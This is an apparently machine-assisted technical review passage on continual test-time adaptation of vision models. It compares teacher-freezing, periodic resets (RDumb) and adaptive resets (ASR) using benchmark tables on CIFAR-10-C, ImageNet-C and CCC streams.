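The main experiment covers AdaContrast, CoTTA, RoTTA and PETAL, a relative of CoTTA that restores weights according to their importance. Four of the five streams repeat a standard benchmark 20 times: CIFAR-10-C, ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and DomainNet-126, where the source model learned from photographs and has to classify clipart, paintings and sketches. The fifth is a CCC-Medium stream of 7.5 million images. Each cell shows the accuracy in per cent with an averaged teacher, then with a frozen one:

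| Method | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | DomainNet-126 | CCC-Medium | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 56.5 | 18.0 | 36.2 | 54.7 | 16.8 | 36.4 |
| **Batch size 64** | | | | | | |
| Batch statistics only | 79.1 | 31.4 | 39.6 | 54.4 | 27.3 | 46.4 |
| AdaContrast | 81.8 → 85.4 | 18.8 → 40.4 | 26.5 → 38.1 | 61.7 → 64.4 | 2.4 → 23.6 | 38.2 → 50.4 |
| CoTTA | 56.0 → 68.3 | 52.8 → 35.4 | 50.5 → 39.5 | 45.6 → 56.0 | 8.3 → 26.3 | 42.7 → 45.1 |
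| RoTTA | 82.3 → 79.7 | 13.2 → 32.9 | 43.4 → 39.7 | 50.3 → 56.6 | 1.1 → 21.7 | 38.1 → 46.1 |
| PETAL | 56.3 → 78.8 | 36.8 → 32.3 | 40.7 → 39.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 13.1 → 16.3 | 41.1 → 44.5 |
| **Batch size 10** | | | | | | |
| Batch statistics only | 75.1 | 26.9 | 36.2 | 49.6 | 22.5 | 42.1 |
| AdaContrast | 72.1 → 84.1 | 2.3 → 39.5 | 8.0 → 35.3 | 47.0 → 63.2 | 0.4 → 21.8 | 26.0 → 48.8 |
| CoTTA | 23.8 → 69.7 | 3.8 → 27.6 | 33.7 → 37.4 | 6.0 → 50.3 | 17.3 → 25.7 | 16.9 → 42.1 |
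| RoTTA | 82.5 → 79.0 | 24.4 → 33.6 | 43.0 → 39.9 | 45.6 → 57.8 | 1.1 → 23.4 | 39.3 → 46.7 |
| PETAL | 68.0 → 74.2 | 3.9 → 28.7 | 37.9 → 36.5 | 47.3 → 50.7 | 0.5 → 13.9 | 31.5 → 40.8 |

On the four repeated benchmarks at a batch size of 64, all 16 combinations of method and benchmark with an averaged teacher were more accurate than the source model after one pass. But over 20 passes, six of them had a lower average accuracy than the source model. Across the whole table, averaged teachers fell at least one point below the source model in 21 of 40 cases, and frozen teachers did so in three.

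Freezing raised every method's average at both batch sizes, and the gains were larger at a batch size of 10 than at 64 for every method except RoTTA. Smaller batches give noisier statistics, and a batch size of 10 produces 6.4 times as many updates from the same images. With β at 0.999, the source model's share of the teacher then falls to 37% after 10,000 images instead of 64,000.

However, a method can avoid collapse and still score lower than batch statistics alone. At a batch size of 64, AdaContrast was the only one of the four methods with a frozen teacher to average higher than that baseline, and on CCC-Medium all four scored below it. RDumb averaged 53.3% in the same comparison, higher than all of them.

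### How a student can surpass a teacher that never changes

On the repeated streams, students usually became more accurate than their frozen teachers. The exceptions at the default learning rates were AdaContrast on ImageNet-R and CoTTA on CIFAR-10-C. Sójka and colleagues attribute the improvement to the different views that the two networks receive. The teacher receives a clean image and the student an altered one, so the student has to use features that survive the alteration to match the teacher.

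A student can also average out its teacher's scattered mistakes. Suppose the teacher labels 60 of 100 foggy images of horses correctly and spreads the other 40 evenly over eight wrong classes. If nothing in the images predicts which ones it mislabels, "horse" is the most common target for any horse-like image, and the student may learn to label nearly all of them "horse". If the teacher instead labels 60 of the images "deer", the student learns "deer". A frozen teacher therefore still passes on its systematic errors, but the student's mistakes do not change its weights.

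Some of the improvement comes from the normalisation statistics. Sójka and colleagues switched off all gradient updates in the frozen versions, leaving only the student's changing statistics. These are averages over the four repeated streams at a batch size of 64:

| Frozen-teacher version | Statistics only | With learning |
|---|---|---|
| AdaContrast | 50.7% | 57.1% |
| CoTTA | 51.1% | 49.8% |
| RoTTA | 46.3% | 52.2% |
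| PETAL | 51.1% | 51.6% |

Learning from the frozen teacher helped AdaContrast and RoTTA substantially, hardly affected PETAL and slightly harmed CoTTA. Also freezing the teacher's statistics at their source values lowered average accuracy by 5.4 points for AdaContrast, 11.1 for CoTTA and 10.6 for RoTTA.

### What freezing costs

At a batch size of 64, freezing the teacher lowered CoTTA's accuracy by 17.4 points on the long ImageNet-C stream and 11.0 points on the long ImageNet-R stream. With its averaged teacher, CoTTA had the best score of any method on both. Even on a single pass, freezing lowered CoTTA's accuracy on all four benchmarks, by 4.5 to 13.6 points. Sójka and colleagues explain that a fixed teacher keeps the student close to the source model, even when moving further away would help.

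A slower average often works better than either extreme. These are the accuracies over 20 passes:

| Stream and method | β = 0.99 | β = 0.999 | β = 0.9995 | β = 0.9999 | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, AdaContrast | 79.3% | 81.9% | 83.2% | 85.8% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-10-C, CoTTA | 14.9% | 55.9% | 68.6% | 78.3% | 68.4% |
| ImageNet-C, AdaContrast | 5.4% | 18.8% | 25.6% | 38.6% | 40.4% |
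| ImageNet-C, CoTTA | 23.6% | 52.8% | 55.1% | 50.9% | 35.4% |

With β at 0.9999, the averaged teacher outperforms the frozen one in three of the four rows. Sójka and colleagues reply that 20 passes are still too few. When they extended CoTTA's run to 100 passes, the version with β = 0.9999 fell below the frozen one. They give the dataset as ImageNet-C in the main text, but as CIFAR-10-C in the appendix and the figure's caption. If the appendix is right, the reversal has not been shown on the stream where freezing hurts performance the most.

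Losing the pull toward the source removes a safeguard, but the fading source share does not determine when a model collapses. On ImageNet-C, the share at β = 0.9999 falls from 9.6% to almost nothing between the 20th and 100th passes, which would fit a late collapse. But CIFAR-10-C has 150,000 images per pass, so the share is already down to 0.9% after 20 passes, and over those passes the slow average still beat the frozen teacher by ten points. With the default β of 0.999, the share on ImageNet-C drops below 1% within four passes, yet CoTTA averaged 52.8% accuracy over 20. CoTTA's random restoration does not explain that score, because accuracy was 53.5% with restoration switched off.

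CoTTA's success on ImageNet-C may depend on seeing the same 75,000 images in every pass. In a single pass through the full benchmark, with 750,000 different corrupted images, Roy and colleagues measured 30.3% for CoTTA, slightly below the 31.5% for batch statistics alone. Each corruption also lasts ten times as long in the full benchmark, which could also explain CoTTA's weaker result.

A compromise is to keep averaging the teacher during the first pass and then freeze it. Compared with freezing from the start, this raised CoTTA's average over the four repeated streams by 2.4 points and RoTTA's by 1.7, but lowered AdaContrast's by 0.3. CoTTA gained 9.6 points on ImageNet-C but lost 6.9 on DomainNet-126. In deployment, the operator would have to decide when to freeze the teacher without knowing how long the stream will last or whether earlier conditions will return.

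### Sensitivity to the learning rate

Whether freezing pays also depends on how well the operator can choose the learning rate. Sójka and colleagues compared three choices, again averaging over the four repeated streams:

| Method and teacher | Default rate | Rate tuned on ImageNet-C with labels | Rate tuned on each stream with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaContrast, averaged | 47.2% | 54.5% | 55.6% |
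| AdaContrast, frozen | 57.1% | 57.1% | 58.3% |
| CoTTA, averaged | 51.2% | 40.0% | 59.5% |
| CoTTA, frozen | 50.1% | 46.0% | 53.1% |
| RoTTA, averaged | 47.3% | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| RoTTA, frozen | 52.3% | 52.4% | 52.5% |

CoTTA does best with an averaged teacher when labels from each stream are used to choose the rate. A deployed system has no such labels, and CoTTA did almost 20 points worse when the rate was chosen on one benchmark instead. Frozen teachers lost less when the rate was poorly chosen.

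Freezing the teacher does not make every learning rate safe, because large steps can still damage the student. At ten times the default rate, CoTTA fell to 4.1% accuracy on ImageNet-C with an averaged teacher but kept 25.7% with a frozen one. RoTTA, however, fell from 32.9% to 4.1% even with a frozen teacher.

The effect of freezing the teacher also varies between networks. With the learning rate tuned for the long ImageNet-C stream, freezing changed accuracy by at most 3.4 points on two vision transformers and a ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. These three have no batch normalisation, but that alone does not explain the small differences, because freezing raised accuracy by 10.3 points for CoTTA and 36.0 for PETAL on a ResNet-26 that uses group normalisation instead, tuned the same way for the long CIFAR-10-C stream. Freezing also helped in a task that assigns a class to every pixel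 and is scored by the overlap between predicted and true regions. On simulated driving scenes that went from day to night 20 times, CoTTA at its default learning rate scored 50.9% with an averaged teacher and 60.8% with a frozen one, compared with 58.4% for the source model.

### Negative flips and feature rank

To look for damage before accuracy collapses, Sójka and colleagues counted *negative flips*, images that the source model classifies correctly and the adapted model gets wrong. The rate is a share of all images, so

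adapted accuracy = source accuracy − negative flips + positive flips

where positive flips are the source model's mistakes that adaptation corrects. With frozen teachers, the negative flip rate stayed steady on every benchmark. With averaged teachers, it rose in most experiments, including CoTTA's run on ImageNet-C, which the researchers take as a sign that CoTTA would eventually collapse there too.

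That prediction is uncertain. The source model gets only 18.0% of these images right, so negative flips cannot exceed 18.0%. CoTTA averages 52.8% accuracy, so positive flips must make up at least 34.8% of the images. Even if CoTTA misclassified every image that the source model gets right, its accuracy would stay well above the source model's unless it also lost many of its corrections.

The researchers also measured the *effective rank* of the student's features, which estimates how many independent directions the features use. They took the features of 150 images, computed the singular values of the resulting matrix, and divided each by their sum to get shares pᵢ. The effective rank is

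exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

The effective rank is 10 if ten directions are equally strong and the rest are zero. It fell sharply, for example by half, in four of the six collapses on the repeated streams at a batch size of 64, and only slightly in the other two. It stayed high with frozen teachers. Measuring it requires no labels, but a monitor that relied on a sharp drop would have missed two of the six collapses.

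### Controlling how fast the teacher changes

Instead of choosing between a moving and a frozen teacher, Roy and colleagues let the data set the averaging factor. Their method, DMSE, computes the average entropy e of the student's predictions on each batch and, with the published settings, uses

β = min(0.99 + 0.01e, 1)

A confident batch with an entropy of 0.5 gives β = 0.995, so the teacher updates five times as fast as usual. At an entropy of 1 or more, β is 1 and the teacher does not change. An entropy of 1 is low for ImageNet, equivalent to spreading probability evenly over fewer than three classes, so DMSE often freezes the teacher on hard images.

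A collapsing model can become very confident, so this rule could make the teacher update fastest toward the student when it should update least. DMSE therefore resets the teacher to its source weights when the student's entropy falls below 0.2.

On the full ImageNet-C benchmark, with 50,000 images per corruption, DMSE had 57.5% error and a version with a fixed averaging factor had 70.2%. RDumb did better than both, at 53.2%. With 5,000 images per corruption, DMSE had 58.1% error and the fixed-factor version had 59.6%, a much smaller difference. Without its teacher resets, DMSE had 59.9% error on this smaller set, so the resets may account for much of the benefit. ETA looked stable on a stream at least as long as the full benchmark, but it collapsed on CCC.

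Belal, Hollard and colleagues (2026), in *DESA-TTA*, use the opposite rule for object detectors, which locate and name the objects in an image. In their method, an uncertain teacher learns faster from the student. They justify this by choosing β to minimise the teacher's expected squared error after averaging. If the teacher's and student's errors are uncorrelated, with average squared sizes T and S, the best value is

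β = S / (T + S)

When T rises from 1 to 4 and S stays at 1, the best β falls from 0.5 to 0.2, so the teacher should move toward the student. But if S also rises to 4, the best β stays at 0.5. The two rules therefore depend on different assumptions about hard images. DESA-TTA's rule is right if the student has adapted better than the teacher, and DMSE's is safer if the teacher's bad labels have already harmed the student.

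DESA-TTA also pulls the student toward its source weights, and the pull gets stronger as the student drifts further from them. On images with 15 kinds of corruption, a plain averaged teacher scored 39.5 in average precision, a standard measure of detection quality. Controlling the averaging factor raised the score to 43.1, using only the pull raised it to 42.2, and combining the two raised it to 48.5. On BDD100K, a longer stream of driving images, the plain averaged teacher scored 20.3, below the unadapted detector's 22.0, while DESA-TTA reached 27.8.

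Targets can also draw on a model outside the adaptation loop. *Test Time Distillation for Continual Model Adaptation* (2026) blends the adapting model's predictions with those of a vision-language model, which was trained on images paired with text. The paper reports a 10.55% advantage over CoTTA on ImageNet-C, in 48% of the time. The comparison is uneven because CoTTA doesn't use a second pretrained model. The blend still includes the adapting model's own predictions, so its mistakes can still influence later targets.

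## Why does periodic resetting match more elaborate methods?

RDumb adapts a model for 1,000 steps, restores the source weights and starts again. It has no teacher, memory or penalty on weight changes. Press and colleagues introduced it as a simple baseline, and on average it beat every method they compared it with. It also had the highest average at a batch size of 64 in the comparison by Sójka and colleagues.

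### The algorithm

1. Store a copy of the source weights.
2. Take the next batch of 64 images, recompute the normalisation statistics and output the predictions.
3. Compute the ETA loss, which ignores uncertain or repetitive predictions and gives the most confident of the rest the largest weights.
4. Take one gradient step on the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers.
5. If the number of steps so far is a multiple of 1,000, replace those scales and shifts with the stored ones.
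6. Return to line 2.

Without line 5, this is ETA. The reset adds almost no memory or time. A ResNet-50 has about 53,100 trainable scales and shifts among its 25.5 million parameters, so a copy of them takes about 0.2 MB. When Lim and colleagues added the reset to ROID, the time per batch stayed at 0.125 seconds.

Earlier methods used resets for other purposes. MEMO, for example, adapts to a single image and altered copies of it, then returns to the source weights because it has overfitted to that image. Press and colleagues describe their work as the first to use resets to prevent collapse.

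### The 2023 results

The closest competing method was EATA, which uses the same loss plus a penalty on weight changes. The table gives accuracies for a ResNet-50. ImageNet-3DCC has 12 corruptions that account for scene geometry, applied here one after another as in concatenated ImageNet-C.

| Method | Concatenated ImageNet-C | Concatenated ImageNet-3DCC | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
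| ETA | 43.8% | 42.7% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 43.6% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 45.2% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

The largest gap, on concatenated ImageNet-C, depends on the strength of EATA's penalty. When Press and colleagues tried a weaker penalty, EATA scored 46.7% there, slightly above RDumb, but only 3.8% on CCC-Hard. Neither penalty strength matched RDumb on both kinds of stream.

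They then repeated the CCC comparison with nine networks. AugMix and DeepAugment alter the training images to make a source model more robust.

| Network | CCC-Medium: source | EATA | RDumb | CCC-Hard: source | EATA | RDumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12.2% | 26.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% | 6.4% | 8.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 17.3% | 30.8% | 37.2% | 1.3% | 7.6% | 10.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 17.3% | 35.4% | 38.9% | 1.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% |
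| ResNet-50, AugMix | 27.9% | 46.5% | 47.0% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 14.7% |
| ResNet-50, AugMix and DeepAugment | 38.9% | 52.3% | 51.9% | 24.3% | 30.3% | 29.9% |
| ResNeXt-101, AugMix and DeepAugment | 47.8% | 58.5% | 58.4% | 15.6% | 36.3% | 35.6% |
| Vision transformer | 42.0% | 38.5% | 50.2% | 22.0% | 8.6% | 23.8% |
| MaxViT | 45.1% | 47.1% | 49.9% | 22.0% | 15.4% | 22.0% |
| Swin transformer | 33.2% | 35.6% | 36.5% | 9.3% | 8.6% | 8.0% |

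On CCC-Medium, RDumb won on seven networks by an average of 4.5 points and lost on the other two by less than half a point. The results were closer on CCC-Hard, where EATA won on four networks, including all three convolutional networks with robust training.

Resetting does not always prevent collapse. With the Swin transformer on CCC-Hard, RDumb scored 8.0% and the source model scored 9.3%, which counts as collapse under Press and colleagues' definition. Resetting every 1,000 steps removes earlier damage, but it cannot help when adaptation does more harm than good within those 1,000 steps.

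### Fast learning and slow decay

Resetting does little harm because ETA adapts quickly. On each of four corruptions that Press and colleagues set aside for tuning, and at every severity, ETA reached its highest accuracy after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps. Accuracy then fell more slowly than it had risen. A model that is reset every 1,000 steps therefore spends about a fifth of its time recovering and the rest near peak accuracy.

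Each reset removes any errors that have accumulated in the weights. The hundredth cycle starts from the same weights as the first, so any damage during it depends on its own 1,000 batches and not on the 99,000 before them. This also makes RDumb easier to test. A tester can learn how it behaves by sampling many separate cycles, whereas with most other methods, good results over a million images don't show how the method will perform on the next million.

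Periodic resetting also leaves the weights unconstrained between resets. If each update moves the weights by at most d, RDumb can move them up to 1,000d from the source weights before a reset, compared with a limit of 99d for ROID. Unlike RDumb's resets, EATA's penalty slows adaptation from the start.

### How much the interval matters

Press and colleagues chose the reset interval using the four held-out corruptions, none of which appears in the test streams. For every order of the four, they ran the corruptions one after another at the highest severity and repeated the sequence until the model had seen 750,000 images. The first row of results below gives the published averages, and the second row is calculated from them.

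| Steps between resets | 125 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 42.1% | 44.4% | 46.0% | 46.7% | 46.5% | 46.4% |
| Implied accuracy in the steps added since the previous column | 42.1% | 46.7% | 47.6% | 47.4% | 46.1% | 46.1% |

A 250-step cycle is a 125-step cycle followed by 125 more steps. If the first half scores 42.1%, the second half must score 46.7% to bring the average to 44.4%. The other entries are calculated the same way. They are approximate because different intervals put the resets at different points in the stream, and rounding alone could shift the last entry by about 0.3 points.

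The second row traces the fast rise and slow decay. It also explains why the optimum is so flat. Let a(T) be the accuracy T steps after a reset and A(T) the average over a cycle of T steps. Then

dA/dT = (a(T) − A(T)) / T

Lengthening the interval between resets raises average accuracy as long as accuracy in the added steps is above that average. Past 1,000 steps, accuracy is only about half a point below the average, so the average hardly changes. Doubling the interval to 2,000 steps lowers the average by 0.3 points, while cutting it to 125 steps lowers the average by 4.6.

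On these corruptions, the implied accuracy from step 251 to step 1,000 is about 47.5%, so the slow start after a reset lowers the cycle's average by only 0.8 points.

Accuracy cannot stay flat on every stream as the reset interval grows, since ETA without resets scored 1.1% on CCC-Medium. Press and colleagues tested no interval above 2,000 steps and tuned on abrupt changes between four corruptions, so it is unknown how long the interval can be on CCC before it becomes harmful.

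Resetting also makes some bad settings less destructive. Press and colleagues varied ETA's entropy threshold from 10% to 70% of the maximum possible entropy, with these average accuracies over CCC:

| Threshold | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% (default) | 50% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EATA | 27.8% | 27.9% | 29.9% | 30.8% | 28.7% | 28.0% | 0.3% |
| RDumb | 31.6% | 32.9% | 33.1% | 32.6% | 30.7% | 25.7% | 16.8% |

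The RDumb paper reports that RDumb won at every setting, but EATA was ahead at the 60% setting. At 70%, EATA was almost always wrong, while RDumb fell only slightly below the source model's average accuracy of 17.6%.

### Has the finding held?

Lim and colleagues added a full reset every 1,000 steps to several methods. Each cell gives the accuracy without resets, then with them:

| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
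|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-50** | | | |
| ETA (with resets, this is RDumb) | 43.2 → 49.5 | 19.0 → 39.4 | 0.3 → 9.8 |
| EATA | 49.5 → 50.0 | 39.2 → 39.9 | 0.8 → 11.1 |
| CMF | 49.3 → 49.0 | 40.6 → 39.9 | 0.9 → 15.0 |
| ROID | 49.9 → 49.7 | 40.5 → 40.1 | 12.5 → 15.4 |
| **Vision transformer** | | | |
| ETA | 45.1 → 60.0 | 33.7 → 50.5 | 1.2 → 23.3 |
| ROID | 60.9 → 60.6 | 52.2 → 51.7 | 14.3 → 25.7 |

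RDumb's scores are within half a point of its 2023 scores at every level, while ETA's score on CCC-Medium differed by 18 points between the two studies. Frequent resets probably also limit how much small differences in code can change the results.

With a ResNet-50, ROID without resets beats RDumb at all three CCC levels, by 0.4, 1.1 and 2.7 points. The original claim that a simple reset matches or beats everything else is therefore no longer quite true on CCC. But resetting still improves ROID by 2.9 points on CCC-Hard, where the most damage builds up, and makes it less than half a point worse on the easier levels.

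*Adaptive and Balanced Re-initialization for Long-timescale Continual Test-time Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes a method that replaces the fixed reset schedule and reports an average of 40.2% over the five streams of the 2023 comparison, 2.3 points above RDumb. RDumb was the paper's best baseline, but all its baselines date from 2023 or earlier, so the result does not show how the method compares with ROID.

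Sójka and colleagues tested RDumb on a wider range of streams. At a batch size of 64, it averaged 53.3%, ahead of EATA at 50.5% and the best frozen-teacher method at 50.4%. It came first on only one of the five streams, CCC-Medium, with 37.0%. On each of the other four, at least one rival beat it by 3 to 11 points, but each of those rivals did much worse than RDumb on another stream or slightly worse on almost all the others. RDumb's average was high because it didn't do badly on any stream.

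At a batch size of 10, RDumb averaged 46.2%, behind AdaContrast with a frozen teacher (48.8%), EATA (47.6%), RoTTA with a frozen teacher (46.7%) and PeTTA (46.3%). The reset interval may be the reason, because Sójka and colleagues reduced the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. If they kept the interval at 1,000 steps, each cycle covered 10,000 images and involved about as much learning as 156 steps at the usual batch size. ETA would then have been reset before it reached its peak. Lim and colleagues varied the batch size from 16 to 128 and likewise found that RDumb did well mainly at its default of 64. An interval counted in images might transfer better across batch sizes, although neither study tested one.

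### The dispute with PeTTA

Hoang and colleagues found that their method, PeTTA, outperformed RDumb on CCC, with 36% accuracy against 25% over 80,000 steps of a CCC-Medium stream. Both 2026 studies instead found RDumb far ahead. Lim and colleagues measured 39.4% accuracy for RDumb and 22.6% for PeTTA on CCC-Medium, and RDumb was also more accurate on the other two levels. Sójka and colleagues measured 37.0% for RDumb and 13.4% for PeTTA.

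In Hoang and colleagues' experiments, however, "RDumb" is RoTTA with a reset every 1,000 images instead of ETA with a reset every 1,000 steps. They chose RoTTA because it can handle streams that group images by class, and they attribute the 1,000-image interval to Press and colleagues. A footnote cites the passage that defines RDumb as the source of this reading, since it uses the same index for input images and steps. But Press and colleagues elsewhere equate 12,500 images with about 200 steps, so each step covers about 60 images.

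The shorter interval of a thousand images, or about 16 batches, leaves RoTTA almost no time to learn. At RoTTA's usual rate, each update moves the averaged teacher 0.1% of the way to the student, so it covers at most 1.6% of the distance before the reset. The 75% error on CCC fits this, since 25% accuracy is below the 27.3% that Sójka and colleagues measured for batch statistics alone on a CCC-Medium stream with the same transition speed.

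Hoang and colleagues also tried longer intervals on their recurring streams, though not on CCC. One of them matched the length of a full pass through the conditions, which happens to be close to the original RDumb interval on two of the four datasets. The errors are averages over 20 visits:

| Dataset | Steps in one pass | RoTTA, reset every 1,000 images | RoTTA, reset after each pass | PeTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
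| CIFAR-10-C | 2,344 | 31.9% | 24.8% | 22.8% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 2,344 | 36.6% | 35.4% | 35.1% |
| DomainNet | 1,136 | 44.3% | 44.2% | 42.9% |
| ImageNet-C | 1,172 | 72.8% | 67.6% | 60.5% |

PeTTA still has lower error in every row, so the mistaken interval does not explain all of its advantage on these streams. The choice of RoTTA explains much of the rest on ImageNet-C. EATA had 60.4% error on its first visit there, before its performance began to decline. Resetting EATA to its source weights before each visit should keep its error near that level, which is about the same as PeTTA's. Resetting would not help on CIFAR-10-C, where EATA had over 80% error from the start because of the grouped classes.

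PeTTA's score on CCC is uncertain, since three codebases have produced very different results, and Sójka and colleagues had to integrate PeTTA's code into theirs. Even the highest figure, the 36% accuracy that Hoang and colleagues report, is slightly below the original RDumb's 37.0% on a stream with the same difficulty and speed. The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that PeTTA beats RDumb on CCC.

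In other tests, the ranking depends on the setting. Sójka and colleagues used five streams in which the classes arrive shuffled. RDumb beat PeTTA on four of them at a batch size of 64, but PeTTA won on four at a batch size of 10, including CIFAR-10-C by 83.8% to 76.8%. On a version of concatenated ImageNet-C that groups the classes, Lim and colleagues measured 47.7% accuracy for ROID with resets every 1,000 steps and 31.6% for PeTTA. Grouping hardly changed either score, so this stream is a much milder test than the grouped CIFAR-10-C stream.

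### Accuracy dips after a reset

A reset discards good adaptation along with bad. Lim and colleagues compared RDumb's accuracy on CCC-Hard over the ten batches before and after each reset. About 60% of resets raised accuracy, by an average of 4.32 points, while the other 40% lowered it by an average of 11.55. On average, a reset lowered accuracy by about two points in the short run.

RDumb's overall accuracy on these streams is 9.8%, so a model can lose 11.55 points only if its accuracy was above that average. The harmful resets therefore tend to interrupt adaptation that is working.

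After a drop, RDumb took an average of 214 batches to regain its earlier level. Lim and colleagues conclude that recovery takes up 20% of the adaptation steps, but that figure applies only to cycles that begin with a drop. Only 40% of cycles do, so the average over all cycles is about 86 batches, or 9% of the steps. The measure is also noisy, because the level to regain is the highest accuracy on any of the ten batches before the reset, and accuracy on a batch of 64 images varies a good deal by chance.

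For a user, the timing of errors can matter more than the average error rate. A driver-assistance camera that gets worse for several seconds at an arbitrary moment may be less acceptable than one with slightly lower but steady accuracy. None of these studies tried running a second copy of the model, reset 500 steps after the first, which would let the system switch to a model that has already recovered but would double the computation.

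### A fixed interval fits some streams better than others

Real-world changes do not follow a 1,000-step schedule, so Lim and colleagues tested resets on their irregularly timed version of CCC-Hard. Resets raised ROID's accuracy from 9.6% to 14.0% on the original stream but lowered it from 16.5% to 16.0% on the irregular one. One likely reason is that a reset often falls in the middle of a long, steady condition, which the model must then relearn. ETA still gained about ten percentage points from the resets, which suggests that badly timed resets are better than none for a method with no other protection.

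The best interval also depends on the rest of the method. In one test, Lim and colleagues replaced their method's adaptive trigger with a reset every 20,000 steps. With the method's other components, ROID averaged 35.9% on three CCC streams, slightly more than the 35.4% from plain resets every 1,000 steps.

Error can also vary widely with the reset interval. Hoang and colleagues tested a version of RoTTA on recurring CIFAR-100-C and found 36.6% error with a reset every 1,000 images, 43.6% with one every 10,000 and 35.4% with one every 150,000. An operator who tried only the first two intervals would have concluded that shorter ones are better, even though the longest gave the lowest error.

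*Adaptive and Balanced Re-initialization for Long-timescale Continual Test-time Domain Adaptation* objects that tuning the interval takes a lot of time. Tuning also requires labels. Someone with labelled clean images can corrupt them artificially and tune on them before deployment, as Press and colleagues did, but how well the chosen interval works then depends on how closely those corruptions match the real conditions.

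### Lost knowledge

When conditions return, a model that has just been reset cannot use what it previously learned about them. On the recurring ImageNet-C stream of Lim and colleagues, ROID without resets improved from 35.3% on the first visit to 38.0% on the twentieth, while ROID with resets went from 35.6% to 35.8%.

That comparison exaggerates the loss. Each visit takes about 313 steps at 64 images per batch, so the reset at step 6,000 comes near the start of the twentieth visit, and the model spends most of that visit recovering. Averaged over all 20 visits, ROID scored 38.0% without resets and 37.2% with them. On the recurring ImageNet-D109 stream, the difference was only 0.2 points.

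The loss can be much larger for a method that keeps learning. On the 20-pass ImageNet-C stream of Sójka and colleagues, CoTTA averaged 52.8% and RDumb 41.7%. That stream favours methods that retain what they learn, because the same images return in every pass. On CCC-Medium, where the combinations of corruptions keep changing, CoTTA scored 8.3% and RDumb 37.0%.

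## Can a model detect when, and how much, to reset?

A fixed schedule resets a model whether it is adapting well or collapsing. SAR, the method that filters images and looks for flat minima, instead tracks the average entropy of the model's predictions and restores the source weights when this average falls too low. Very low entropy is a sign of possible collapse because a collapsed model makes all its predictions with near certainty.

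Such a rule has to trigger only when confidence is extreme. DMSE, for example, resets its teacher when entropy falls below 0.2. With 1,000 classes, that means a probability of about 98% on the top class if the others share the rest equally. By then, the model may have been doing badly for a long time.

Lim and colleagues added SAR's reset rule to ROID on one stream from each level of CCC. Accuracy hardly changed on the two easier levels but fell from 11.8% to 5.3% on CCC-Hard. They don't explain the drop. The rule may have reset the model so often that it had little time to learn, since batch statistics alone give about 7% accuracy at that level.

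### How ASR decides

ASR, the adaptive reset that Lim and colleagues propose, looks for predictions piling up in a few classes. It processes each batch as follows:

1. It averages the logits over the batch and converts the averages into class probabilities p(c).
2. It computes the *prediction concentration* C = Σ p(c) log p(c), which is entropy with the sign reversed. With 1,000 classes, C runs from −6.91 for an even spread to 0 when one class has all the probability.
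3. If C is no higher than a threshold, the threshold moves slightly toward C. The new threshold is μ × old threshold + (1 − μ) × C.
4. If C is above the threshold, ASR resets part of the network and returns the threshold to its starting value. For a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes, this is −ln 500, or −6.21.

ASR resets layers from the output end, because earlier research found that wrong labels damage the last layers first. The share of layers it resets is

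r = 0.5 + 20 × (C − threshold), up to a maximum of 1

Averaging logits and then converting the result to a probability gives confident predictions more influence than averaging the probabilities directly. Suppose a two-class model gives class 1 a logit of 6 for one image and −1 for another. The average probability of class 1 is 63%, but the average logit of 2.5 corresponds to 92%. When Lim and colleagues averaged the probabilities instead, accuracy on CCC-Hard was only 0.69%.

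In a hypothetical run, C stays near −6.60 and μ is 0.99. The threshold starts at −6.21 and falls to −6.581 after 300 steps. The next batch has a C of −6.569, which exceeds the threshold by 0.012 and triggers a reset. The share of layers to reset is 0.5 + 20 × 0.012 = 0.74, so ASR restores the last 11 layers of a 15-layer network. An excess of 0.025 would have reset all 15.

The threshold in Lim and colleagues' algorithm can only fall between resets, although they describe it as a baseline that rises when predictions become more skewed. Any batch that would raise it triggers a reset instead. As the threshold approaches the usual concentration of predictions, ordinary variation between batches will eventually cross it, even if the model is healthy. ASR's resets are therefore partly like scheduled resets at irregular intervals.

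### Recovering important weights

To recover useful learning after a reset, ASR also adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ̄ᵢ)²

Here θ̄ᵢ is a long-run average of the adapted weight, and Fᵢ is the weight's importance, which ASR estimates from squared gradients, as EATA does. The penalty pulls weights toward their values from earlier adaptation, rather than toward the source model as EATA's does. Between resets, ASR averages the weights equally over all steps, because the most recent weights are the most likely to be damaged. At each reset, it mixes this average into the long-run average at 10%.

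Two settings depend on φ, the share of images on which the source and adapted models disagree. The penalty strength λ is 5φ². The setting μ, which controls how quickly the threshold falls, is 0.85 + 0.15φ on a ResNet-50. When the models disagree more, the penalty is stronger and the threshold falls more slowly.

The published rule starts the long-run average θ̄ᵢ at zero, so after the first reset it is only 10% of the adapted value, and it takes 22 resets to reach 90%. Unless the code corrects for this, the penalty initially pulls weights toward values that are too small.

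### What adaptive timing and depth contribute

Lim and colleagues report a correlation of 0.88 between concentration and accuracy for ETA on CCC-Hard. The sign is probably reversed, because by their definition higher concentration should go with lower accuracy. The correlation fell to 0.77 when they removed the largest 10% of logits, so a few extreme values do not explain it. But ETA collapses completely on this benchmark, so the correlation may mainly reflect the difference between the working and the collapsed model, which is easier to detect than the start of a collapse.

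The gains in accuracy are more direct evidence. Over the nine CCC-Hard streams, ASR raised ROID's accuracy from 12.5% to 22.2%, while fixed resets every 1,000 steps gave 15.4%. ASR raised ETA to 17.1% and CMF to 21.0%, well above their scores with fixed resets. On CCC-Easy and CCC-Medium, where fixed resets slightly hurt ROID, ASR improved it by 1.5 and 2.3 points.

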